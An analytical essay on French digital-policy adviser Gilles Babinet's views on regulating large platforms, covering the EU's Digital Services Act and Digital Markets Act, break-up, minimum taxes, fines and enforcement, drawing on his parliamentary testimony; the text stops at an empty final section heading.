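# Gilles Babinet on regulating big tech platforms: the DSA, the DMA and competition

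## Who Gilles Babinet is and what the two EU laws require

Gilles Babinet (born 1967) is a French entrepreneur and author who has advised French governments on digital policy on and off since 2011. He was the first president of the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), the government's digital advisory council, and co-chaired it from 2021 until the government replaced the council in 2025. In hearings and newspaper columns, he has argued about how Europe should deal with the large American platforms, which French politicians call the Gafam (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft). Much of this concerns two EU regulations from 2022. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms handle illegal content, recommendation systems and risks to society. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes fixed duties and bans on the largest platforms to keep digital markets open.

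### Career and offices

Babinet started his first company at 22 and went on to found others in building work, design, mobile music and data tools. The mobile-music firm, Musiwave, sold for €139 million, according to the CNNum's press kit for its 2021 appointments. Nicolas Sarkozy's government set up the CNNum in April 2011 with Babinet at its head, and he stayed for fourteen months. In 2012 the digital minister Fleur Pellerin named him France's Digital Champion, one of a network of national envoys to the European Commission, a role that carries no vote on EU legislation. He returned to the CNNum as vice-president in 2018 and became co-chair with Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles in February 2021.

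He did much of his policy writing for the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank funded by companies. His work there includes a 2013 report calling for a "digital New Deal" and later studies of big data and higher education. He also co-wrote *Être souverain en 2030* (Babinet and Lenoir, 2020), an article about who governs digital infrastructure, and signed it as the institute's adviser. The article starts from the premise that states lose sovereignty as societies go digital.

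The CNNum no longer exists. On 12 June 2025 Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital technology, announced its successor, the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique (French AI and Digital Council). Anne Bouverot and Guillaume Poupard took over from the two CNNum co-chairs, according to ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum*. Babinet was given the task of expanding Café IA, a programme of public meetings about AI that the CNNum had started, nationwide. Ten days before the announcement, at a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, he had mentioned a recent meeting with the minister about expanding the programme to its full scale. A decree of 4 September 2025 made the change law, and an order of 8 September appointed the members. The new council's *The AI and Digital Council* page lists both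 texts. Babinet does not appear in the council's member directory.

It is less certain whether he is still Digital Champion in late 2026. *Gilles Babinet*, a page from the speakers' bureau A-Speakers, describes him as Digital Champion and leader of Café IA, but it is undated advertising. It would be safer to call him a former CNNum co-chair and give a date for the other two titles.

### A change of mind about the internet

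On 4 June 2025 Babinet began a statement to the foreign affairs committee by admitting an "error of judgement": he had long believed that the internet would be a pillar of democracy. According to the minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 69* (2025), he traced this belief to the 1990s, when the Berlin Wall had fallen, Francis Fukuyama's idea of a general convergence on liberal democracy was circulating, and the columnist Thomas Friedman presented the internet as necessarily leading to democracy. He said that events around the start of the 2010s, which he did not name, reversed this perception.

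He had told much the same story in December 2022, with more detail and less contrition. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 15* (2022), he refers to his column the week before in the business daily *Les Échos*, about the shift from a utopian to a dystopian view of digital technology. He said "we" had all been convinced that the internet would bring democracy and education to everyone, especially in emerging countries, and growth without inflation. He dated the end of that belief to the Snowden affair of 2013, when a contractor for the US National Security Agency exposed mass surveillance. Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data for political campaigns, and other scandals made things worse. In his account, platforms that had claimed to serve the common good turned out to have interests of their own, sometimes sharply opposed to it.

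Babinet's early writing gives only partial evidence that he held the view he later recanted. The optimism in Babinet (2011), *Notre pays a tout pour devenir un grand de l'Internet* ("Our country has everything it takes to become an internet great"), is about jobs. He cites a McKinsey study, commissioned by Google, that credited the internet sector with 700,000 direct jobs in France and a quarter of the country's growth, and forecast another 450,000 jobs by 2015. He complains that politicians see the internet as a source of new taxes, including a "Google tax" on advertising. His seven proposed measures deal with university courses, research partnerships, business clusters, open government data, a single ministry, venture capital and tax credits. None addresses the conduct or market power of platforms. The column doesn't mention democracy, and the closest it comes to a political promise is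 a closing remark that growth would let the French gradually forget their anxious debates about welfare funding, the integration of minorities and crime.

The 2011 column shows that Babinet saw the internet as an industry France was neglecting. We have only his later account that he also expected it to strengthen democracy, but this is plausible, since the belief was common at the time and he gains little by inventing it. It is less clear when he changed his mind. By November 2015 he had published a column whose title called Islamic State the "monstrous child" of the internet years. A title is weak evidence, but it suggests that he was thinking about political harm well before Cambridge Analytica became widely known in 2018.

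His explanation of what went wrong is mostly economic. Platforms make their money from advertising, advertisers pay for traffic, and anger brings more traffic than careful argument. In 2022 he said that polemical posts draw six times as much traffic as complex ones. In 2025 he said, citing studies "at Stanford", that hateful remarks are amplified six to eight times as much as articulate ones. He named no study either time, and polemic and hatred are different things. The figures should therefore carry little weight, though his economic explanation does not depend on them.

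Babinet did not come to see social networks as inherently anti-democratic. He disagreed in part with Asma Mhalla, a specialist in the politics of technology who testified beside him in 2022 and argued that their business model, biased algorithms and capture of attention had made them so. He did not think that economic liberalism naturally tends to corrupt democratic principles, and he cited Adam Smith and Alexis de Tocqueville on the need for strong checks on economic power. He also thought that authoritarian governments usually lose by controlling information, since they end up deceiving themselves. In 2025 he still valued social networks as an alternative source of news in a country where a few owners hold much of the press.

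He made the same qualification that June, when he told another committee that democracy "is not soluble in social networks as they stand", meaning roughly that the two do not mix. By his account, trolls took the sentence out of context, and thousands of angry comments presented him as an enemy of democracy. The words "as they stand" are important to his position because, if the defect lies in how the networks currently work, legislators can try to change how they work, as the two EU laws do.

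### The Digital Services Act

The DSA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of 19 October 2022, covers nearly every company that carries or stores other people's content for users in the EU, including internet access providers, web hosts, marketplaces, app stores and social networks. A company's duties depend on its size and role. The heaviest duties apply to "very large" online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

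The regulation sets procedures and leaves it to other EU and national laws to define which content is illegal. It forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor what users post. A hosting service must give people a way to report illegal content, and when it removes or restricts a post, it must tell the author why. An online platform must state in its terms the main criteria used by its recommendation algorithm, the software that decides which posts or videos a user sees and in what order.

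The very large services must also assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" that their service creates, including risks to elections, public debate, minors and mental health. They must then take reasonable measures against those risks and pay for an independent audit. They must give vetted researchers access to data and offer users at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling. That version is still the platform's own, and the DSA does not require a platform to run an algorithm that the user brings from elsewhere. Babinet wants a future law to add that requirement.

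National authorities and the European Commission share enforcement. Each member state has a national coordinator (in France the media regulator, Arcom), and the authority in the country where a company has its EU base supervises it for most purposes. Only the Commission enforces the special duties of the very large services. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, with separate penalties for supplying false information or for each day of delay.

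### The Digital Markets Act

The DMA, Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of 14 September 2022, has a much shorter list of addressees. It binds "gatekeepers", companies that the Commission has designated because businesses depend on their platforms to reach customers. The law presumes that a company qualifies if it meets these tests:

- a turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion;
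- a "core platform service", such as a search engine, app store, operating system or social network, in at least three member states;
- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users of that service in the EU, for three years running.

A company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a company that falls below the thresholds. In September 2023 it designated ByteDance (TikTok's owner) and all five Gafam companies: Alphabet (Google's owner), Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. It added Booking in May 2024.

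A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of rivals in its search results or store. It may not combine a user's personal data across its services without consent. It must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and it must allow other app stores on its operating system. Large messaging services, but not social networks, must provide interoperability when a competitor asks, so that users of the two services can exchange messages.

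Lawyers call this *ex ante* regulation because the rules bind a company in advance. Under ordinary competition law, the Commission must first show that a company dominates a market and has abused its position, which can take most of a decade. In 2010 the Commission opened a case against Google for favouring its own shopping service, and it reached a decision in 2017. Under the DMA, the Commission need only show that a gatekeeper has broken a listed rule.

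The Commission alone enforces the DMA, though national competition authorities can investigate and assist. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% if the company repeats the same or a similar infringement, for the same service, within eight years. The DSA's 6% maximum equals about three weeks of a company's revenue, and the DMA's 10% and 20% equal about five and ten weeks. If a gatekeeper breaks the DMA's rules systematically, the Commission can also order structural remedies. These could in principle include the forced sale of a business, but Babinet opposes break-ups.

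### The hearings as a record

Babinet has written columns, books and think-tank papers, but his fullest statements on the two laws come from hearings at the Assemblée nationale. In 2021 he appeared before a fact-finding mission on digital sovereignty, where, according to the minutes, he endorsed the opening statement and proposed going straight to questions. The cultural affairs committee heard him on 7 December 2022 about the right to information. On 2 June 2025 he appeared before a commission of inquiry into TikTok's psychological effects on minors, and on 4 June before the foreign affairs committee, about threats to Western democracies.

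In December 2022 both regulations had just become law and neither yet bound the platforms, so Babinet could only forecast their effects. By June 2025 he could comment on results. The minutes record spoken remarks rather than a written argument. He spoke from memory, and deputies rarely pressed him on a figure. Some errors may be the clerk's. For example, the 2022 minutes describe Smith and Tocqueville as founding fathers of American democracy, though Smith was a Scot and Tocqueville a Frenchman.

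Party politics also shaped the questions. Emmanuel Macron's camp had lost its absolute majority in June 2022, and the 2024 snap election left the chamber without any majority. In June 2025 Babinet complained that Twitter showed him only far-right content, although he did not lean that way. Michel Guiniot, of the right-wing Rassemblement national, replied that a witness's political opinions were of no interest and that Babinet should stand for election if he wished to share them. Guiniot's colleague Guillaume Bigot and Sophia Chikirou, of the left-wing La France insoumise, both told Babinet that regulation was a distraction from American ownership. Bigot wanted France to build its own French-language platforms rather than add rules. Chikirou called EU regulation ineffective because it did not address who owns the infrastructure, and she proposed that networks should need a licence in advance,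 as broadcasters do. Babinet replied that the DSA was already a charter of that kind but was too little enforced, and that an overly strict one could lead to censorship.

The TikTok inquiry called for stricter application of the DSA in its September 2025 report. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, it also called for stiffer penalties of up to 6% of global turnover, which is already the maximum under the DSA.

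Babinet appeared at that hearing with Jean Cattan, the CNNum's secretary general. Cattan, not Babinet, argued for interoperability and for treating social networks as infrastructure that other companies can build on. When the rapporteur asked what the council had contributed to the DSA, Cattan cited earlier CNNum reports, one on the attention economy from early 2022, informal contact with ministers' offices and a monthly working group. The economy ministry ran the negotiations. Babinet co-chaired the council when the 2022 report appeared, but the proposals in it are not necessarily all his.

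Babinet himself has said little about the DMA. In 2022 he mostly mentioned it together with the DSA. At a hearing on 4 June 2025, he listed a French act of 2004, the DSA, the Data Governance Act and the AI Act as the laws available against disinformation and foreign interference. He left out the DMA, probably because the committee had invited him to talk about democracy and the DMA is a law about markets.

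## Market power: against break-up, for European rivals and a minimum tax

Babinet expects that the large American platforms will not be broken up. He wants Europe to develop companies of the same size and to make the existing platforms pay a minimum tax. He made most of these arguments in short replies to deputies, and his reasons changed between 2018 and 2025.

### Break-up

Babinet first opposed a break-up on diplomatic grounds. When Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, appeared before the European Parliament in May 2018, some European lawmakers were threatening to dismantle the company. Soon afterwards, in the Institut Montaigne interview *Facebook and the Challenges of Online Information* (2018), Babinet said that dismantling it would be "very aggressive towards our American partner" when a trade war was already latent.

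Babinet argued that competition had come to depend on data, and that newcomers stayed out of the market because Facebook held the data and controlled access to it. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had just given users a right to take their data elsewhere, but it did not define the conditions for doing so. As an alternative to break-up, Babinet suggested requiring Facebook to provide continuous, real-time access through a programming interface, which start-ups could use to improve their own algorithms. He thought this could lay the foundations of "antitrust in the data age".

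By December 2022 Babinet had a different argument. According to the Assemblée nationale's minutes, he said the platforms "ne seront pas démantelées" ("will not be broken up") because they give rise to digital ecosystems and centralise data in the countries where they are established. He concluded that Europe had to produce its own platforms.

This explains why Washington might hesitate to break up Google. It is much less clear why Brussels should hesitate, since Babinet himself says most of the benefit goes to the United States. Even the United States has broken up companies central to its economy. Standard Oil was split into 34 companies after a Supreme Court ruling in 1911, and AT&T gave up its local telephone networks in 1984.

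Supporters of break-up argue that a company that owns a marketplace and also sells in it will always gain by favouring itself, so a regulator who leaves the company whole must police it indefinitely. A US congressional report of October 2020 recommended separating such businesses for roughly this reason. The French economists Marc Bourreau and Anne Perrot were more cautious. In *Il est grand temps de mieux réguler les Gafam* (2020), written for the Conseil d'analyse économique, they accepted break-up as an option but thought it costly and uncertain, to be kept as a last resort. They preferred to make platforms announce technical and commercial changes in advance, and to let users move their contacts and conversations to a rival service along with their data. Sébastien Soriano, then head of the French telecoms regulator, proposed tougher antitrust rules for Big Tech in a personal paper, *A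 Robin Hood Regulation to Free Us From Big Tech* (2019).

Babinet's 2018 proposal is close to what Bourreau and Perrot wanted, except that they kept break-up as an option. A regulator who has ruled out break-up has less leverage when a company stalls on data access.

### What the courts did

American judges have so far mostly borne out Babinet's forecast. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, largely by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but in September 2025 he refused. He instead banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, a remedy much closer to what Babinet had suggested for Facebook in 2018. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg rejected the Federal Trade Commission's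 case against Meta, so Meta kept Instagram and WhatsApp.

Babinet's forecast was right about both outcomes, but neither judge relied on his 2022 reasoning, so the rulings do not show that platforms are safe because ecosystems depend on them. Mehta did not think Google's conduct justified such a drastic remedy, and he saw new competition coming from AI chatbots. Boasberg found that the commission had not proved Meta still held a monopoly, given the competition from TikTok and YouTube.

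The search and Meta rulings did not settle the matter. Both sides appealed in the search case, and the Federal Trade Commission appealed against the Meta ruling in January 2026. In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market. The Justice Department asked her to order the sale of Google's advertising exchange, but she had not decided by the end of 2025. In September 2025, the European Commission took the preliminary view in its own advertising case that only a sale of part of the business would end Google's conflict of interest. A forced sale of the exchange would contradict Babinet's forecast as he worded it, though Google would still own its search engine, Android and YouTube.

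### Selling start-ups

In 2022 Babinet also said that acquisitions of start-ups are welcome. He argued that founders who get rich reinvest in the local economy and so help a digital ecosystem form. He added that earlier economy ministers had endangered France's ecosystem by trying to isolate it from the United States.

Babinet's own career fits the argument, since he sold Musiwave to an American company, Openwave, and went on founding businesses in France. He did not name the ministers, but the best-known case is that of Arnaud Montebourg, who in 2013 stopped Yahoo from buying a majority of the French video site Dailymotion. The site stayed European-owned and fell far behind YouTube. It might have done no better under Yahoo, which bought the blogging platform Tumblr that same spring and later wrote off much of the price.

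Jean-Claude Raux, a Green deputy, had just put the opposite case to him. Raux credited the DMA with progress on transparency and interoperability but said it had failed to tackle the "wild" acquisition of innovative European start-ups with complementary technologies. This criticism is largely correct. The DMA obliges gatekeepers to tell the Commission about planned purchases of digital companies, even small ones, but this duty does not let the Commission block them. The DMA lets it temporarily ban acquisitions only after a gatekeeper has systematically broken the law's other rules.

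Economists who want stricter merger control usually point to Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Competition authorities cleared both deals, and Facebook absorbed two services that might have grown into rivals. Babinet responded by discussing the founders' money and did not address the loss of a potential competitor. A sale can both make founders money and remove a competitor, so the size of each effect matters, but he gave no figures.

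The difficulty is greater for Babinet than for most defenders of acquisitions because he also wants Europe to have its own platforms. For that to happen, some of Europe's most promising companies would have to turn down American offers, or someone would have to stop them from accepting.

### What European rivals would need

On 4 June 2025 Babinet was more pessimistic about existing markets. According to the Assemblée nationale's minutes, he said that the internet develops in phases (online shopping, then smartphones, then social networks, then AI) and that the time for launching a new social network of the current kind had passed. He said that Qwant, the French search engine meant to compete with Google, had failed because it could not make up a twenty-year delay, and that the leading companies' algorithms had become so sophisticated that direct competition was "illusory". But he saw AI as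 a possible new opening.

Qwant has remained tiny beside Google, but Mehta's findings suggest that technical delay is only part of the explanation, since Google also paid to be the preinstalled search engine. If access to data is the real barrier to entry, as Babinet himself argued in 2018, regulators can lower it, and direct competition is less hopeless than he made it sound in 2025.

Even in a new market, he said, European companies would not have enough capital or a home market with a single set of rules.

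On capital, he called for unified European financial markets and for funded pensions, in which workers' contributions are invested, to create large pools of long-term money. France mostly pays its pensions out of current contributions. Citing OpenAI, he said that investments once counted in tens of millions of dollars now ran to tens of billions. In 2022 he had put yearly venture capital at under €100 billion in Europe, $480 billion in the United States, $160 billion in China and $120 billion in India. The Indian figure is about three times the actual amount in 2021, a record year, and the American one is also too high, but Europe did have less venture capital than the United States.

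Babinet (2018) had already discussed the single market in *Europe and the Digital Single Market*, where he cited the end of mobile roaming charges as a sign of how far the European digital market had changed in five years. In 2025 he gave the example of Doctolib, a French medical booking service that had won a significant share of its home market and then had to start again from nothing in Germany. He said an American start-up has 320 million consumers under one set of rules from the beginning, because Al Gore had barred the states in 1993 from legislating on the internet.

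No such ban exists. Two later federal laws come closest. A 1996 law overrides state laws that would make platforms liable for most of what their users post, and a 1998 law stops states from taxing internet access. Otherwise the states legislate a great deal. California passed a broad privacy law in 2018 and many other states followed, while Texas and Florida passed laws on how social networks moderate posts. When Babinet spoke, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which would have made little sense if states already had no power to regulate AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban four weeks later.

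The contrast between the American and European markets is weaker than Babinet suggested, particularly because the GDPR, the DSA and the DMA apply throughout the EU. American companies do still have a large market with one language and a common federal law. Doctolib is also an awkward example, because much of what it has to relearn in Germany concerns health insurance, medical software and the way doctors work, which common internet rules would not change.

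Doctolib's history also supports Raux's side of the argument about acquisitions. In 2018 it bought MonDocteur, its main French competitor, in a deal too small to require approval. In November 2025 the French competition authority fined Doctolib for abusing its dominant position and treated that purchase as part of the abuse. A European company can grow to a useful size by the same methods that people object to when the Gafam use them.

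Two recent articles dispute the idea that capital and common rules would be enough. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Sovereignty in Europe Rests on Antitrust Battles Against US Tech* notes that Europe has set aside billions of euros for local technology without reducing Silicon Valley's lead, and that policymakers now look to antitrust to make room for European firms. Project Syndicate's *The Missing Ingredient for European Tech Sovereignty* argues that the Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package, a plan for investment in AI, chips, cloud computing and open-source software, will fall short without an equally ambitious effort against market concentration.

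Babinet could fairly reply that Europe has not yet met either of his conditions, so their failure proves little. The point about concentration is harder for him to answer, because more capital will produce more start-ups but will not stop a dominant company from shutting them out or buying them.

### Sovereignty and ownership

Before these hearings, Babinet had treated sovereignty mainly as a question of what the state can understand and check. In 2020, he and Lenoir argued that the state should stand beside digital companies, not above them. It would set the objectives, demand transparency, draw on the companies' expertise, and build enough of its own to audit them and impose penalties. They noted that digital business models sometimes do not fit the usual understanding of a monopoly, but they mentioned antitrust only briefly, as one of the "immense" tasks to complete by 2030, and did not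 say what a new antitrust framework should contain.

The Commission proposed the DMA that December. In *Digital Markets Act*, which opened an Institut Montaigne series on the proposal, Babinet and Polyakova (2021) described the DMA as an attempt to limit the gatekeeping power of large digital companies.

Three months later, at the hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Mission d'information de la Conférence des Présidents* (2021), rapporteur Philippe Latombe asked whether Europe should regulate through laws such as the DMA or compete and impose its own standards. Babinet barely touched on regulation, and neither antitrust nor break-up came up. He said that the EU's institutions were inadequate, especially where investment budgets need unanimous agreement, and called for applied research on the model of DARPA, the American defence research agency. He said that sovereignty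 can only come from a political project and now depends on technology, and he regretted its association with hostility to globalisation or to the Atlantic alliance.

Babinet was speaking for himself, since the CNNum had not yet taken a position. He disagreed with the French data protection authority and the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, over the Health Data Hub, a national health database that Microsoft hosted. He thought people should be able to use the largest cloud providers once they had weighed the risks, which he accepted could include intelligence gathering. His co-chair, Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles, was more wary. She thought it short-sighted to depend completely on such companies and recommended spreading vital functions among several suppliers, as a bank spreads its investments.

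Sophia Chikirou made a similar point more forcefully in 2025, asking why France kept the data of its local authorities and health system on servers owned by American companies, which remain subject to American law wherever the servers are. Babinet mentioned a planned EU certification scheme for cloud services and said he did not see the problem, because where data is stored makes no difference to a platform's algorithms.

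That was a good answer about recommendation algorithms, but Chikirou had asked about legal control. Six days later, a Microsoft France executive told the Sénat under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. Her point about legal control was stronger than her proposal to license social networks in advance. Babinet had raised the risk of censorship, and an EU directive of 2000 also forbids member states to require prior authorisation for online services of this kind.

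Guillaume Bigot based his argument for French-language platforms on the position of creators who use YouTube and Instagram. He said a change in an American company's terms of use can end a French creator's income overnight, as had happened to friends of his. Another Rassemblement national deputy, Angélique Ranc, had made an economic argument in 2022. She said the American and Chinese giants grew with the help of favourable conditions at home and massive public contracts, so France should urgently help European giants to emerge.

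Babinet replied to Bigot with the point about Qwant and missed phases. He did not address the creators' dependence, which would remain even if every rival platform failed. When several deputies raised sovereignty in 2022, he talked about universities. He said Britain had 47 start-ups worth over a billion, compared with 24 in France, and that half of the British ones came out of universities. He did not respond to Ranc on public contracts. The issue still divides Europe, and *Toward European Digital Sovereignty* (Chimits, Lebaudy and Vauchelle, 2026) lists the taboo around giving preference to European suppliers among the remaining obstacles.

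### Two different taxes

The 2022 minutes briefly record that Babinet welcomed France's backing for a 15% minimum tax on company profits and said it was essential to apply the tax, as several European countries were delaying it.

His complaint was justified. Well over a hundred countries had agreed on the 15% minimum tax in October 2021, but EU tax laws need unanimous approval, and first Poland and then Hungary had blocked the directive. Hungary dropped its veto five days after the hearing, and the rules began to apply at the end of 2023.

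The minimum tax rules cover multinational groups in any industry with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million. If such a group makes a profit of €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, another country, usually the one where the group has its headquarters, can collect roughly €10 million more to bring the rate up to 15%. This reduces the benefit of moving profits to a tax haven. The tax does not directly address market power, and Babinet presented it as a matter of economic sovereignty.

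The Trump administration rejected the agreement in January 2025. A year later, the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits made outside their borders. American groups still owe the minimum taxes that many countries, including France and Ireland, charge on profits made on their own territory. The measure that Babinet wanted Europe to speed up is therefore in force in 2026, but it is weaker for all five Gafam companies.

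France has had a separate digital services tax since 2019. It takes 3% of certain digital revenue, such as targeted advertising and marketplace fees, whether or not the company makes a profit. The government set thresholds of €750 million in digital revenue worldwide and €25 million in France (Institut Sapiens, 2019). It expected about thirty groups to pay, most of them American. Benoit Potterie, a rapporteur on the bill, told the Assemblée nationale that the tax met a very strong public demand for digital giants to contribute more. The Sénat had called an EU proposal for a similar 3% tax imperfect but necessary, and the least bad short-term solution.

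Raux complained in 2022 that the French tax was already due to disappear. The government had promised to drop it once an international agreement gave countries a share of the taxes on the largest companies' profits, but that agreement never took effect and the tax remained. In October 2025 deputies voted to double the rate to 6%, but the Assemblée rejected that part of the budget the following month, and the rate was still 3% at the start of 2026.

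When Raux brought up the French tax in front of Babinet, Babinet addressed only the 15% minimum tax. He came closest to giving a view on the French tax in 2011, when he complained about a "Google tax", eight years before the current one existed.

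## The DSA and DMA: advance rules, larger fines and a choice of algorithm

Babinet supports the DSA and the DMA but thinks they don't go far enough. In December 2022 he called them a major advance because they introduced *ex ante* duties. By June 2025 he was complaining that the Commission did not fully enforce the rules it had. He also wants fines worth several months of a company's revenue and a right for users to replace a platform's recommendation algorithm, neither of which EU law provides.

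### European rules, set in advance

The Google search cases are a rough test of whether *ex ante* rules help. The earlier shopping case took seven years under ordinary competition law. Under the DMA, the Commission opened an investigation into similar conduct in March 2024 and reached a decision in July 2026. The rules saved time, but the fine was much smaller. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, while its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) puts the fine for favouring Google's own services in search at €460 million. Part of the difference is that Google had only been subject to the DMA's duties since March 2024.

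Babinet also argued in 2022 that no single country has enough weight to regulate the platforms. According to the Assemblée nationale's minutes, he said the laws that had made them adapt were all European. Julien Odoul, of the Rassemblement national, replied that European sovereignty does not exist because sovereignty belongs to nations. His objection concerns legitimacy and does not answer Babinet's practical point. The EU's Court of Justice strengthened that point in November 2023, when it ruled that a member state cannot impose general rules on online services based in another member state. Most of the large American platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

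He was much less enthusiastic about France's own attempt, the Avia law of 2020, which would have given platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal hate speech after a user reported it. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, struck down the main provisions as a disproportionate limit on free expression. Babinet said that he and the CNNum had always had constitutional reservations about the law, and that the DSA had restored order to the debate.

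A short deadline backed by a fine encourages platforms to remove too much, because they can be fined for leaving up an illegal post but lose almost nothing by deleting a lawful one. The DSA reduces this problem by judging a company's procedures rather than each post. But Babinet wants far heavier fines, which would make cautious companies more likely to delete. He has warned about censorship himself and firmly opposes ending online pseudonymity, which he considers almost a constitutional principle. He has not explained how to raise the fines without encouraging excessive removal. One way would be to reserve the largest fines for breaches of duties that have little to do with speech, such as giving researchers access to data.

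### Sharing moderation with users

As an alternative to stricter control, Babinet proposed letting users take part in moderation, as they do on Wikipedia. He said that Oxford research had found fewer errors per page there than in the *Encyclopædia Britannica*. The best-known comparison, which *Nature* published in 2005, found slightly more errors in Wikipedia, about four per article against three in *Britannica*. An Oxford pilot study from 2012 was more favourable to Wikipedia but used a very small sample.

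Wikipedia's editors also have to settle on one text for each article, so they have to argue until they agree. Social network users have no common text to settle, and the nearest equivalent is probably Community Notes on X, where users write corrections and the software publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that reposts fell by about 46% once a note appeared, but by only about 12% over the whole life of a post, because most of the spread had usually happened before the note appeared.

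In 2022 Babinet also predicted that the two laws would help finance the news media and would probably lead platforms to rely more on established outlets. This forecast has held up poorly. Neither law makes platforms pay for news, and in 2023 Meta closed its Facebook News section in France, Germany and Britain.

### Fines in days of revenue

Babinet said in 2022 that companies would take regulation seriously only when a fine equalled several months of revenue rather than a few days or hours. The DSA's maximum fine is about 22 days of revenue, and the DMA's is about 37. Only the DMA's higher limit for repeated infringements, about 73 days, comes near what he wants.

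Most of the actual fines have been tiny by comparison:

| Date | Company | Law | Fine | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple | DMA | €500 million | 13 hours of revenue |
| April 2025 | Meta | DMA | €200 million | 12 hours |
| December 2025 | X | DSA | €120 million | 2 to 3 weeks |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | DSA | €550 million | a day and a half, for its owner Alibaba |
| July 2026 | Google | DMA | €890 million | 22 hours, for its owner Alphabet |

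The estimates use annual revenue for the last full year before each fine. X does not publish accounts, so its estimate is based on an assumed revenue of $2.5 billion to $3 billion a year, in line with press estimates. X's figure differs from the others because the company is small by comparison, and its fine may have come fairly close to the legal maximum. The AliExpress fine, for failing to stop sales of counterfeit and unsafe goods, was the largest under the DSA at the time (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). It followed a penalty for Temu, another Chinese marketplace (Chávarri, 2026, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*).

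Babinet was right about the size of the fines but wrong about the origin of the DSA's maximum. He said that negotiators had cut it from 10% to 6% near the end of France's EU presidency in the first half of 2022, and he called this the law's most important limitation. But the Commission had already proposed 6% in December 2020. He may have been thinking of the DMA, which the Commission proposed on the same day with a maximum of 10%. Even 10% would have been little more than one month of revenue.

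He also often says that when regulators fine one of the Gafam, its share price rises the same day because investors are relieved. Facebook's shares, for example, rose by almost 2% in July 2019 on news of a $5 billion American fine. But such a rise is weak evidence, since investors have often priced in the fine already and the whole market may be rising, as it was on the day of the Apple and Meta decisions.

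A better argument for his position is that a fine deters a company only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of being punished, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. If breaking a rule earns €3 billion and the company has an even chance of escaping punishment, it still profits on average when the fine is below €6 billion. Nobody outside Google knows how much it earns by favouring its own services, but the amount could easily exceed €460 million.

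Regulators can also put pressure on platforms by ordering them to comply. Marie-Laure Denis, who heads the French data protection authority, told the TikTok inquiry just before Babinet's hearing that such orders matter even more than fines, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 20* (2025). The July 2026 decisions against Google included one. PPC Land's *EU fines Google 890 million euros* (2026) reported that Google had 60 days to comply or face periodic penalties. Under the DMA these can reach 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about $55 million a day for Alphabet, which over a year would far exceed the original fine.

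In 2025, Babinet also proposed that judges increase fines when a company appeals and loses, so that companies no longer benefit from hiring good lawyers to file appeal after appeal. EU courts can already raise a fine on appeal but very rarely do. A routine increase would also punish companies with reasonable grounds to appeal.

### The "trembling" hammer

On 4 June 2025 Babinet told deputies that the Commission had "le marteau qui tremble", a trembling hammer. He blamed the confrontation with the United States and Vice-President J. D. Vance's repeated accusation that Europe censors speech. According to the Assemblée nationale's minutes, he expected deputies to find this controversial.

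He had a good case about the DSA at the time. Its special duties had applied to the first very large platforms since August 2023, but the Commission had not fined anyone, even though it had accused X of several breaches almost a year earlier, in July 2024. His case was weaker for the DMA, since the Commission had fined Apple and Meta six weeks earlier.

The later decisions mostly contradict him. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in its advertising case, under ordinary competition law. American pressure did have some effect, as the Commission reportedly delayed the decision for several days after its own trade commissioner objected. It fined X that December, and Washington responded by barring Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the DSA, from entering the United States. The July 2026 fines on Google came even as President Trump threatened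 retaliation, according to McNeil's *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said "We will not hesitate to use our tools," according to JURIST's *European Commission fines Google $1 billion over breaches of Digital Markets Act* (2026).

Only his complaint that enforcement is slow still holds. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took until 3 December 2026 to reach a preliminary finding on scam advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, but it stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual risk assessments, so a company can apparently file the paperwork every year without solving the problem.

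The threat of a fine is sometimes enough to change a company's behaviour. In November 2026 Meta avoided a fine by promising to make illegal posts easier to report. Users had previously needed up to 20 clicks, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026). This is some evidence against Babinet's view that only enormous fines change behaviour, although simplifying a form costs Meta little, and changing its recommendation algorithm could cost much more.

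### Opaque algorithms and bad design

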